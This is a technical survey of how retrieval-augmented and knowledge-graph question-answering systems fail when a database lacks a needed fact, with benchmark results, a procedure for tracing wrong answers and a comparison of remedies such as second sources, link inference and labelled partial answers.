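A database query can be invalid because it uses a relation that isn't in the schema, or it can be valid but have a relation reversed. If the question is what enzyme K inhibits, the reversed query looks up what inhibits K and returns receptor R instead of factor T.

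A program may also find a fact and then discard it. For example, a similarity filter may delete the middle triples of the pathway from hormone H to gene G because they look irrelevant to the question. Search agents (language models that choose their own searches) can make a similar mistake with web pages. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a question whose answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid. The agent's search listed three of the four pages known to contain the answer, but the agent instead opened a page about the largest mosques and named the wrong mosque.

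Some agents stop searching too early. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the model Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, even though it was told to use a search tool and the questions require many searches. Other agents keep searching without making progress, as PathSeeker's model did when it repeated a search word for word in the adiponectin example.

Databases and websites can also fail to respond, and a program may mistake this for missing data. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked whether citations written by AI agents referred to real papers. Its first check counted a citation as fabricated whenever a server temporarily refused a request, which inflated the count of fabrications more than tenfold. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites an earlier finding that broken links and inconsistent server responses are enough to make strong models fail at citation tasks.

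Finally, a long search can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once, because each result normally stays in the prompt until the search ends. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports that Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for such searches, ended 38% of its runs on one benchmark without an answer, nearly always because the context window was full. To save space, the program described in *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) returns only the most relevant snippet of each passage and replaces any snippet that the model has already seen with a short reference. The model can retrieve the surrounding text if needed.

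### Why the answer still reads as complete

The model that writes the answer receives only what the search returned. Nothing in the prompt marks where a triple is missing, and a similarity search always returns its top results, however poor they are.

Ma and colleagues use the term "retrieval hallucination" for a search that hides a gap. When the right link is missing, the program picks the best of the remaining candidates and continues from there until it has built what looks like a complete chain. Suppose a search misses the triple (enzyme K, inhibits, factor T) but finds that enzyme K activates factor M, which activates gene G, a route that exists only in nerve cells. The prompt then contains an unbroken chain from the hormone to the gene with a single inhibition in it. Asked about the liver, the model will answer that the hormone lowers the gene's activity, although the hormone raises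 it there.

Models also decline fewer questions when they are given retrieved text. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Some of this drop is appropriate, because retrieval supplied many of the answers. But when the retrieved text was not enough to answer the question, these 2024 models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined.

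Citations can make an incomplete answer look more reliable. In Jeong's corrected check, more than 99% of 4,863 citations referred to real records. But one language model classified 15.9% of the real ones as not supporting the claim they accompanied, and another classified 10.6% that way. For example, one agent gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an ophthalmology paper that never mentions vaccines.

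### Failures when searching a graph

In *Mindful-RAG*, Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to classify these errors. They studied about 435 wrong answers by StructGPT, a system that used GPT-3.5 to search the general-knowledge graph Freebase. They reviewed a tenth of the errors by hand and had a language model help sort the rest into eight categories. They describe the first five in the table as reasoning failures and the other three as structural limitations.

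| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread question | It gave the city where Justin Bieber was born instead of the country. |
| Wrong relation | Asked where Andy Murray started playing tennis, it looked up his place of birth. |
| Ambiguity | It could not pick out Serbian from a list of languages spoken in Serbia. |
| Lack of precision | It gave 2000 as the year of George W. Bush's election and left out 2004. |
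| Missed constraint | It could not narrow down Jackie Robinson's teams to his first. |
| Encoding | It gave one of the graph's internal codes as the location of a company. |
| Unsuitable marking | It listed the right years for a baseball team, but the marking program expected "1983 World Series", not "1983". |
| Limited query processing | It replied "Need More Information", but the program sent nothing back. |

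None of the categories is a missing fact, which makes sense because the questions came from WebQSP, a set based on Freebase itself. The paper counts choosing the wrong relation as a reasoning failure, but it is also a retrieval failure because it keeps the needed fact out of the prompt. The unanswered request for more information is a browsing failure. The paper reports that most errors were reasoning failures but does not give a count for each category.

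Ma and colleagues later examined graphs that language models had extracted from text. Five models of different strengths made the same kinds of errors in different proportions. Vague, misattached or reversed relations can lead a search to the wrong entity, an error the paper calls "retrieval drift". Missing links and dropped details, such as dates, lead to retrieval hallucination.

The CS-RAG paper tested the effect of these errors on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA. HippoRAG2, the graph method that did well on medical guidelines, gave exactly the right answer 52.3% of the time with a graph extracted by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only 12.9% with one extracted by the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. CS-RAG scored 54.8% and 51.6%, respectively. When its best candidates don't clearly stand out, CS-RAG turns to the original text, which still contains the facts that the extraction missed.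 A system that uses a curated pathway database has this protection only if it can also search the papers behind the database.

The threshold for this check affects how often the search continues on weak evidence. On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, switching from a strict threshold to a lenient one raised the share of steps at which the search accepted the graph's candidates from 25.6% to 80.9%, and lowered the share of exactly right answers from 34.1% to 25.7%. The lenient setting also retrieved about a third as much text as the strict one, so having less evidence may explain some of the drop.

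Failures also depend on how the model accesses the database. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compared three ways of answering 40 pharmacology questions. GPT-4o answered 30 correctly on its own and 34 when it wrote its own database queries. Using ready-made query templates, which need only a few details such as a protein's name, produced 39 correct answers. Three of the six failures with model-written queries came from following links that don't exist in the graph, and one came from requiring an exact name where a partial match would have worked. Another was counted as a failure even though the empty result was correct.

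The templates prevent invalid queries, but they can answer only the types of question that someone anticipated. The comparison comes from the database's makers, who also wrote the templates and the benchmark. Even if the templates answered every question the written queries did, plus five more, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

### Separating search from reasoning in search agents

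BrowseComp-Plus can be used to measure search failures separately from gaps in the source. Its parent benchmark, BrowseComp, asks for obscure facts that take many web searches to find. Because the web changes constantly and no one knows exactly what a commercial search engine covers, a wrong answer on BrowseComp could have several causes. Chen and colleagues therefore built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They kept the 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions for which human annotators could confirm that the documents supported every clue, so the collection covers all the remaining questions by design.

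They then gave each model a keyword or embedding search. Two of the models also answered with oracle evidence, meaning all the supporting documents and nothing else. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Keyword search | Embedding search | Oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | Not tested |

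GPT-4.1 got only 6.5% of questions wrong when it was given the right documents, and annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient for those questions too. Most of its errors with either search tool therefore came from not getting the evidence. Part of the reason is that the search tools showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score with embedding search rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

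These oracle scores are probably higher than a model would achieve on pathway questions. At least one document for each question contained the final answer, so the model mainly had to find and connect statements. In a pathway question, the triples between hormone H and gene G don't state the hormone's overall effect, so the model has to work it out.

Liu and Zhu used the same collection to study six newer open-weight agents. They counted an error as a retrieval gap if the agent never found a document sufficient to answer the question, and as a utilization gap if it found one but still failed. Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of the errors for five of the agents, while the sixth, Kimi K2.6, had slightly more utilization gaps. Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2% of questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 68.6%, but Kimi would benefit most from making better use of the documents it finds, and DeepSeek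 from better retrieval.

More searching did not lead to more correct answers. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, scored 74.1% and typically made 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.0% and typically made 33. Across the agents, accuracy closely followed the share of relevant documents found and had almost no relation to the amount of text read. Successful runs usually found their evidence early, while failed runs continued much longer without finding all of it. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86–92% of each agent's correct answers.

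About three-fifths of Tongyi DeepResearch's unfinished runs had found no sufficient document (calculated from the published figures). The others had found one but still ended without an answer. A larger context window might have helped those runs, but the runs without a sufficient document needed better searches. Time limits also leave questions unanswered. In *MERRIN* (2026), a test with noisy web evidence, Google's Gemini Deep Research ran out of time on 33.1% of questions after searching for up to 15 minutes.

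Other studies give very different shares. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp to exploration failures, in which the agent never found a reliable direction for its search. In *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts identified the decisive mistake in 1,243 failed runs. The most common cause was poor handling of candidate answers, at 27.2%, so searching too narrowly must have caused a smaller share.

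The disagreement comes largely from what each study counts. Liang and colleagues kept only failures that an expert could explain from the run's record alone. If an agent never came near the right document, its record may contain no obvious mistake, so their sample probably has too few of these failures. Liu and Zhu had a list of the right documents, so they could detect these failures.

### Papers that scientific agents miss

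Scientific search agents also miss much of the relevant literature. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that agents find with those that experts cited in published surveys. The best agent in the main test, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the cited papers. In a repeat with three newer agents, the best result was 25.1%, achieved mainly by listing more papers, many of them irrelevant. Experts choose among papers that make the same point, so an agent that misses a cited paper may still find the same fact in another.

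*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find the papers that had inspired later research. About half of these papers never appeared in an agent's search results. Agents also discarded many that were easy to find. Of the target papers that an ordinary search program ranked in its first 100 results, one agent kept 57% among its top choices and another kept 48%. Follow-up searches sometimes helped, and one found a target paper that the ordinary search had ranked below 100th. Other follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed the remaining papers.

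Sometimes the agent cannot open the paper at all. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites estimates that 46–50% of new scientific papers are open access, so an agent without subscriptions may miss about half of the relevant work, depending on the field. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested several tools against 102 known articles related to the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Three online assistants found 40, 16 and 7 of them, and two coding agents found 42 and 15. The paper attributes the results mainly to access. Publishers blocked some tools but not others, many searches covered only titles and other catalogue information, and some older articles exist online only as scanned images.

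A review based on such a search can still look thorough to a reader who doesn't know the field. The same paper cites Poe and Dryer's argument that AI-written reviews tend to cite a few classic papers and many very recent ones, but skip the decades in between because the tools can't get past publishers' paywalls.

The choice of search tool matters even when the needed papers are accessible. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports a test on 91 biology questions whose source papers were all available in full in Europe PMC. GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% correctly without retrieval, 70.3% with a general web search and 78.9% with the paper's own search program. Since no source paper was missing, the remaining errors with that program must have come from the search, the reasoning or the marking. The difference between the two search tools is only about eight questions, so it could be partly chance.

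Agents may also decide not to search. Jeong gave agents ten biomedical tools, including access to KEGG. On 525 unsolved research questions, GLM-5.1 answered or declined without using any tool 65% of the time, DeepSeek-V4 62%, and Qwen3.6 22%. On another set of especially hard questions, tools did not measurably help GLM-5.1 or GPT-5.5. No database contains a settled answer to these questions, so the result is weak evidence of how much tools help with established facts. But if an agent never queried a database, its wrong answer does not show that the database lacks the information.

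### Tracing a wrong answer

To trace errors, a team needs a complete record of each run, including every search, every result or error message, and the final prompt. It also needs a specialist to list the facts each answer requires. The team can then check each wrong answer in three steps.

1. Look for each needed fact in the database by hand, under every synonym and in both directions, as in a coverage audit.
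2. Look for each fact in the final prompt. If one is in the database but not in the prompt, go back through the record to see whether the search never returned it or the program dropped it later.
3. Put the needed facts in a new prompt, with nothing else, and ask the question again several times. This is the oracle-evidence test. The prompt should contain the individual steps but not the conclusion, since otherwise it tests only whether the model can copy an answer.

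| All facts in the database? | All facts in the prompt? | Right with oracle evidence? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Missing database entry |
| Yes | No | Yes | Retrieval failure |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Context dilution |
| Yes | Yes | No | Faulty reasoning |

Some wrong answers have more than one cause. If the database lacks a fact and the model also fails with oracle evidence, adding the fact alone won't correct the answer. It is simplest to count such an error under the first step that failed and also record the oracle result. When the model fails with oracle evidence, the team should also check the answer key and the marking, because the model may have been right.

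The record should label tool errors separately from searches that returned no results. Otherwise, if KEGG's server didn't respond during a run, the specialist may find the missing fact there the next day and wrongly conclude that the query was badly written.

Tracing a failed run to its decisive mistake by hand is slow, and language models can't yet do it reliably. The failed runs that Liang and colleagues collected average 65,100 tokens each. In 58.7% of runs, their best system, which uses GPT-5.5, located the decisive mistake within the range that experts accepted. It did this and also identified the cause correctly and proposed an adequate repair in only 32.3% of runs. The proposed repairs still helped Kimi K2.6, whose accuracy on one benchmark rose from 34.0% to 45.1% when it resumed its failed runs with them.

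### The sufficient-context test

The second step of the tracing procedure requires a list of needed facts for every question. Joren and colleagues developed a cheaper test that needs neither this list nor the correct answer. A question Q and its retrieved text C have sufficient context if

there is an answer A′ such that A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

For example, the statement "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

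A language model can apply this test automatically. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right label for 93% of 115 examples that people had labelled, with an uncertainty range of about 87% to 96%. A program that checked whether the correct answer appeared in the text was right 81% of the time, and it needed to be given that answer in advance.

If the test finds that the text behind a wrong answer was sufficient, the problem probably lies in how the model used it. If the text was insufficient, the team still has to check whether the database or the search was responsible. In MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, although the benchmark supplies the text for each one. Insufficient context is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Across the test sets, the strongest models still answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context correctly. They sometimes had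 learned the answer in training, guessed correctly between two options, or used the text to fill in one missing step.

For cell pathways, the test detects a broken chain but not a missing branch. The four triples from hormone H to gene G support a plausible answer, so they count as sufficient even if the search missed a second branch through which the hormone suppresses the gene. A team that studies interventions should therefore also check whether the search looked for other links into each entity on the path.

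Newer systems use similar tests during the search. *MARA* (2026) describes one that grades the retrieved text as sufficient, partially sufficient or insufficient. A model can then describe what is missing to guide the next search. CS-RAG checks each step separately, but it measures how clearly one candidate stands out, not whether the text answers the question.

ProClaim, a system for checking scientific claims, repeats its search until a classifier rates the evidence as sufficient. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports that ProClaim matched experts' judgments on 80% of claims about protein interactions when it used the paper's search program. A simpler system that used the same program without repeating the search matched them on 66%. ProClaim also extracts and labels each piece of evidence separately, so the repeated searches may account for only part of the difference.

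### A worked example with 1,000 questions

The results of a trace can guide repairs, as the starting figures for the accuracy formula show. Those figures are 60% coverage, 80% search success, and accuracy of 90% when the prompt contains the needed facts and 55% when it doesn't. The invented results below apply them to 1,000 questions.

| Needed facts | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
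| Not all in the database | 400 | 220 | 180 |
| In the database but not in the prompt | 120 | 66 | 54 |
| In the prompt | 480 | 432 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 718 | 282 |

The database accounts for 180 errors, or 64% of the total, which is a reason to add entries or a second source. Repairs such as a better synonym table, checks on queries, or a rule to keep whole paths together are more likely to help with the 54 search errors, and the record of each run shows which of these would help most. For the remaining 48 errors, a shorter and better-ordered prompt is more likely to help if the model answers correctly when given oracle evidence, and a stronger model if it doesn't.

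These counts don't equal the number of answers that each repair would correct. Adding every missing fact to the database without changing the search would produce 112 more correct answers, not 180, because the search would still miss some of the new facts and the model would misuse others. A perfect search would add 42 correct answers, and perfect use of the evidence would add 48. Improving how the model uses evidence could help slightly more than improving the search, even though the search causes more errors.

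The balance between database gaps and search errors also changes after each repair. With a complete database, the search would fail on 200 questions instead of 120, and search errors would rise from 54 to 90. A team should therefore trace a new set of errors after any major change.

Tracing a random sample of 100 of the 282 errors would be enough to show that the database is the main problem. The sample would contain about 64 database errors, 19 search errors and 17 errors in using the evidence. The Wilson interval for the database share would be 54% to 73%. The intervals for search (13–28%) and use of evidence (11–26%) overlap too much to show which share is larger.

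The team should also trace some of the right answers. In this example, the model gave 286 of its 718 right answers without all the needed facts in the prompt. It relied on memory or luck for those answers, so they may change when the team switches models, and their citations can't support every step.

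## What to do when the database lacks the answer

If most errors trace to missing entries, a better search won't help much. A team can add another source, infer the missing link from the rest of the graph, let the model supply it from memory, or repair the database. If none of these works, the system should say that the evidence is insufficient. Adding a second source is the best first step because it gives readers something to check, which an inferred or remembered link may not. Most tests of these remedies use general-knowledge questions.

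### Adding a second source

A second database helps if an audit shows that it covers questions the first one doesn't. Retrieved text can fill other gaps, such as recent findings and details of dose or cell type.

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, describe a system that searches a graph and Wikipedia side by side.

1. A model divides the question into smaller ones.
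2. For each of these, one agent follows links in the graph while another reads the closest-matching Wikipedia passages. Each proposes an answer and gives its reasoning.
3. A third agent, the judge, compares the two answers, settles on one and rewrites the next question accordingly.
4. A model writes the final answer from the record of these steps.

To test the system on real gaps, the researchers collected current Wikipedia text about entities in older benchmarks. A model then wrote questions about facts missing from Freebase, a graph that no longer receives updates, and people checked and corrected the questions. Freebase lacks only a relation for 162 of the 200 questions and also lacks an entity for the other 38. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with DeepSeek-V3 on these questions and on the two sets with random deletions.

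| Method | Real gaps | CWQ, 40% deleted | WebQSP, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, direct answer | 28.5 | 50.1 | 68.8 |
| Unaided, step by step | 51.0 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| Think-on-Graph | 46.5 | 52.0 | 70.2 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 49.5 | 60.4 | 78.1 |
| Graph and Wikipedia | **84.5** | **62.0** | **81.7** |

On the real gaps, the two methods that used only the graph and the model's memory did slightly worse than the unaided model reasoning step by step. Adding Wikipedia improved results greatly, but the questions came from Wikipedia, so it was almost certain to contain the answers. On the random deletions, the system's lead over Generate-on-Graph was only 1.6 and 3.6 points. The gain from adding PubMed to a pathway graph will depend on how often papers state the missing links.

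Another option is to search text only when the graph fails. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5 7B to do this in *Plan Then Retrieve*. When the graph returns nothing, the program prompts the model to search the web, and the model receives the top three documents. During training, a small penalty discouraged the model from relying on the web when the graph was complete. The next table shows how much the web search helped.

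| Question set | Graph only, 40% deleted | Graph and web, 40% deleted | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 62.6 | 67.2 | 80.7 |
| WebQSP | 83.4 | 86.3 | 90.6 |
| GrailQA | 69.1 | 73.3 | 84.6 |
| SimpleQuestions | 57.3 | 62.4 | 76.9 |

Web search recovered between a quarter and two-fifths of the accuracy lost to deletions from the graph. The estimate is rough because the model could also search the web in the runs with the complete graph.

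The main new risk is that the sources disagree. A passage may describe nerve cells when the question is about the liver, or a newer paper may contradict the database. A judge that returns only one answer hides the conflict, so a scientific system should show both findings and their sources.

### Inferring the link from the graph

Sometimes the rest of the graph implies the missing fact. For example, related proteins often have the same targets, so if a close relative of enzyme K inhibits factor T, enzyme K may inhibit it too. *GR-Agent* describes a system that searches for such indirect evidence and keeps a record of promising relations and paths. When researchers removed the triples that directly supported the answers, the system did better than other methods that needed no training and about as well as trained ones.

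El Khatib and Difallah use statistics and embeddings instead. Their system, Explore-over-Graph, first works out which relations an entity is likely to have. If F(t, r) is the number of times that entities of type t have relation r, the score of that relation is

F(t, r) / Σ F(t, r′), summed over all relations r′.

If most enzymes in a graph have an "inhibits" link and enzyme K has none, the program will consider adding one. To find what K might inhibit, it uses ComplEx, a method that learns a list of complex numbers for every entity and relation. The score of a possible triple is

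φ(h, r, t) = Re(Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ),

where Re takes the real part and t̄ᵢ is the complex conjugate of tᵢ. Because of the conjugate, "K inhibits T" can score differently from "T inhibits K". The language model then chooses from the highest-scoring candidates.

With GPT-3.5 and 40% of the needed triples deleted, the system answered 77.6% of WebQSP questions correctly with link prediction and 62.0% without it. Filling gaps explains only part of this difference. Removing link prediction also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on the complete graph, probably because link prediction helps the model choose among existing links. With 80% of the triples deleted, removing it lowered accuracy by only 5.3 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

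El Khatib and Difallah also tested two much stronger models. The table shows their accuracy with 40% of the needed triples deleted.

| Model | Question set | Unaided | Think-on-Graph | Explore-over-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | WebQSP | 79.1 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | CWQ | 74.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | WebQSP | 80.7 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CWQ | 62.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

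Following only the existing links did not really improve on the unaided model in three of the four comparisons. Explore-over-Graph beat the unaided model in all four, by 2 to 6 points. Most of its remaining errors occurred because the right entity was not on the list of candidates.

Embeddings may work less well for pathways. They are trained on an entity's existing links, and little-studied genes have few. Activation and inhibition connect the same kinds of molecules, so the scores may not show which is more likely. A high score also gives the reader no reason to believe the link.

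*Beyond Explicit Edges* describes a looser method that lets a search jump between entities with similar embeddings even if no link joins them. For a pathway, such a jump is a useful lead for further searching, but similarity alone doesn't show that one molecule acts on another. The method sends simple questions to ordinary text retrieval to save computation.

### Letting the model supply the link

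A language model may have learned the missing fact in training. Generate-on-Graph, which Xu and colleagues built for incomplete graphs, alternates between reasoning, searching the graph and generating new triples. In one of their examples, the question is which time zone Apple's headquarters is in. The graph places the headquarters in Cupertino but has no time zone for the city.

1. The program selects the most relevant triples found so far, such as (Cupertino, located in, California).
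2. The model uses these and its own memory to propose the missing triple, (Cupertino, time zone, Pacific Standard Time). It repeats this several times to reduce errors.
3. The model checks its proposals and keeps the ones it considers most likely.

The generating step itself raised accuracy only slightly, from 48.6% to 50.6% on CWQ with Qwen 1.5 72B and 40% of the needed triples deleted. Elsewhere the paper gives 49.2% for what appears to be the same test, so the gain may be smaller. Xu and colleagues suggest that the option to generate triples sometimes led the model to guess instead of searching the graph further.

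Apart from answers that the marking program wrongly rejected, most errors were hallucinations, in which the model treated a final answer as correct although the evidence did not support it. The method also depends heavily on what the model learned in training. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Generate-on-Graph scored 49.5% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 13.5% with Qwen2.5 7B on Liu and colleagues' questions about real gaps. Since models often recall poorly the same links that a curated database lacks, a system should use this method only after a full search.

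### Repairing the database or retraining the model

The remedies described so far repeat the same work for every question. If the same gap keeps appearing in traces, it is better to add the missing fact to the database permanently. Song and colleagues point out that web searches made while answering questions can reveal missing triples to add to the graph. These should be stored with their sources in a separate layer until a curator has checked them. Otherwise, a wrong guess becomes a database entry that later answers cite as evidence.

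Retraining the model on a knowledge graph teaches it facts that are already in the graph, so it doesn't fill gaps in the graph. Fonseka and Jha built one graph of gastroparesis and one of diabetes, each with about 6,000 triples, and trained Qwen3 14B on a question about every triple. They then tested it with a second set of questions about the same triples. They used another language model to classify each wrong answer as the result of an invalid triple, a bad question or a failure to learn the fact. For facts the model had failed to learn, they trained it on more questions about those triples and tested it again, for nine or ten rounds.

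The repaired models reached 100% accuracy, but only on a cleaned set of questions. For example, one gastroparesis model initially got 243 of 6,018 questions wrong. After repair and the removal of 96 triples, it answered all 5,922 remaining questions correctly. A reviewing model had judged 47 of the removed triples to be valid facts that the gastroparesis model hadn't learned.

Repair was most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. On five-step questions about gastroparesis, the original model scored 83.5%, and the first round of training raised this to 90.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 93.4% with repair and 90.6% without it.

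All these questions were multiple-choice and came from the graphs, so the results don't show whether the method helps with facts the graphs lack. Training on some triples can also make the model forget others, so Fonseka and Jha had to retest every triple after each round. A retrained model still needs retrieval if its answers must cite sources.

In *Knowledge-Augmented Long-CoT Generation for Complex Biomolecular Reasoning*, Lyu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with paths from PrimeKG. They aim to make better use of existing knowledge instead of completing the graph, and report the clearest gains on questions that require several steps.

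### Correct links without a source

One safeguard for inferred and remembered links is to accept only those that a retrieved passage supports. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* tested whether this separates true links from false ones. The researchers deleted known triples from Freebase so they could check each link a system added against the original graph. They also searched the full text of 6,040 Wikipedia articles for a passage that stated each added link.

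They compared Generate-on-Graph with their own system, TGComplete, which looks for text when it reaches a missing link, takes a candidate from it and calculates a score:

score = 0.35 × min(1, n/n₀) + 0.65 × s

Here n is the number of articles in which the two entities appear close together, and n₀ is the number needed for full marks. The value of s is 1 if the model judges that the text supports the link, 0.6 if it is uncertain and 0 if the text doesn't support the link. TGComplete accepts a link that scores at least 0.5 and doesn't conflict with the graph. Otherwise, it searches up to two more times and leaves the gap open if it still finds no acceptable link.

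The table shows the results for 300 questions from each set, with Qwen2.5 7B and 40% of the needed triples deleted.

| | CWQ, Generate-on-Graph | CWQ, TGComplete | WebQSP, Generate-on-Graph | WebQSP, TGComplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Links that exactly match a deleted triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Links with textual support, according to a different model | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
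| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

TGComplete added fewer links, and a larger share of them matched a deleted triple. The differences in correct answers are small enough to be due to chance. The percentages of matching links understate how many links were true, because a true link may not be among the deleted triples.

The most surprising result is that 76–96% of the correct links had no supporting passage in any of the articles, across the four main tests with 20% or 40% of the needed triples deleted. The researchers call this the provenance gap. For example, "English" and "Cyprus" appeared together only through a mention of James II of Cyprus, which doesn't show that people speak English there. For Generate-on-Graph on CWQ, about 4% of both correct and incorrect links had a supporting passage, so the lack of a passage was almost no help in judging whether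 a link was true.

The gap may be smaller for cell pathways. Many Freebase facts are database-style details that prose rarely states, but curators take pathway links from papers. Most correct links should therefore have a source. The study also required one passage to state the whole fact, and didn't search tables or the wider web. A pathway link may still be hard to verify if the evidence is in a figure or spread over several papers.

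TGComplete's check was also too lenient. Its formula gives a link the model calls uncertain 0.39 for that part of the score, so the link can pass if the two entities appear together in enough articles. Models also judge their own work generously. When TGComplete ran with DeepSeek-V3, that model judged 33.7% of the accepted CWQ links to have textual support, while a different model found support for 14.1%. The model that checks a link should therefore differ from the one that proposed it.

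### When to accept an unsourced link

The case for accepting unsourced links is that a correct link helps the user even if no one can find a passage that supports it. Between 24% and 50% of the links that TGComplete rejected were correct, so requiring a source discards many correct ones. A biologist looking for the next experiment would rather see a good guess than nothing, and can test it. Stronger models should also guess correctly more often than the small model used in most of these tests.

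The case against letting the model guess missing links is that readers can't tell which guesses are right, and the guesses seldom affected the answer. Of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers on CWQ, 66.1% were reachable through real links in the graph and 30.5% came directly from the model's memory. Only 3.4% depended on an added link without textual support. Accepting every link that TGComplete rejected would have connected the question to the right answer for only 2.7% of the questions it got wrong on CWQ and 5.3% on WebQSP.

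The low dependence on added links is a finding about two particular systems, not about graph completion in general. El Khatib and Difallah's 15.6-point gain from link prediction seems to contradict it, but their method also helps the model choose among existing links, and it draws its candidates from patterns in the graph instead of from memory.

It is also unlikely to hold for questions about cell pathways, where one wrong sign can reverse the conclusion. A question about a country's government, by contrast, may have several routes to the same answer. But a correct guess about a pathway is also more valuable, so whether the model should guess depends on how the answer will be used.

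If a scientist will treat the answer as a hypothesis and test it, the system should include unsourced links and label them. Every link that decides the outcome needs a source if someone will use the answer to choose a treatment, another program will act on it without a check, or an auditor will have to reconstruct how the system reached it.

### Declining to answer

Whether a system should answer at all depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and no answer is worth 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when

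p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L).

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, that threshold rises to 90%.

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the prompt lacked at least one needed fact for 520 of them, and the model got 286 of these right and 234 wrong. If it declined all 520, it would avoid 83% of its errors, and 90% of its remaining answers would be right. But it would also lose 286 correct answers, so declining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This policy also requires a reliable test of whether the evidence is sufficient.

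The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer, and many later systems make refusals less likely by design. Generate-on-Graph responds to "unknown" by searching one step further. Liu and colleagues' system draws on the model's memory if the graph or Wikipedia has too little evidence, and again before the final answer. Song and colleagues' system also draws on the model's memory when it reaches its search limit. TGComplete can refuse to add a link, but the system around it still answers the question.

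The benchmarks encourage guessing because they count only correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal. A team that wants its system to decline when the database lacks the answer must measure this separately. It can take questions the system normally answers correctly, remove a triple needed for each one from the database, and count how many the system then answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines. It should also test the same questions with the full database, because a system that declines everything would pass the first test.

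### An answer that shows its gaps

A refusal can be partial. If the database lacks only the link between enzyme K and factor T, the other three links are still useful. The following format separates those three links from the model's guess about the missing one.

```
Question: In liver cells, does hormone H raise or lower the activity
of gene G?

Answer: Probably raises it, but one link has no source.

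From the database (release 12):
E1. Hormone H activates receptor R. Source: paper A.
E2. Receptor R inhibits enzyme K. Source: paper B.
E4. Factor T activates gene G. Source: paper C.

Inferred by the model:
M1. Enzyme K inhibits factor T. From memory.

Not found:
Any link between enzyme K and factor T in the database or in PubMed.

What would change the answer:
If enzyme K activates factor T, hormone H lowers the activity of gene G.
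```

The retrieval program should fill in the database section, because a model could put its own guesses there. The program should also write the "not found" section from the search record and list any source that failed to respond. Under the open-world assumption, "not found" means only that the search found no link. For a high-stakes decision, the first line should be "Undetermined", and the rest should stay the same.

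### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on why the fact is missing and how serious a mistake would be. In the table, a "low-cost" error is one that a later experiment or review would catch.

| Type of gap | If an error costs little | If an error costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Fact is too recent or outside the database's scope | Search papers or a second database and cite the result | Do the same, but have a specialist read the source |
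| Other entries imply the fact | Infer it from the graph and label it | Use the inference to guide a search, and decline if no source turns up |
| Database has no field for a detail, such as cell type | Add passages to the prompt | Confirm that the passage matches the cell type or patient in question |
| Sign of a link is unknown | Give the likely effect and show how the other sign would change it | Give both possible effects without choosing one |
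| No source contains the fact | Offer a labelled guess for testing | Decline and name the missing fact |
| Same fact is missing for many questions | Add it to a provisional layer with its source | Have a curator check it before the system uses it |
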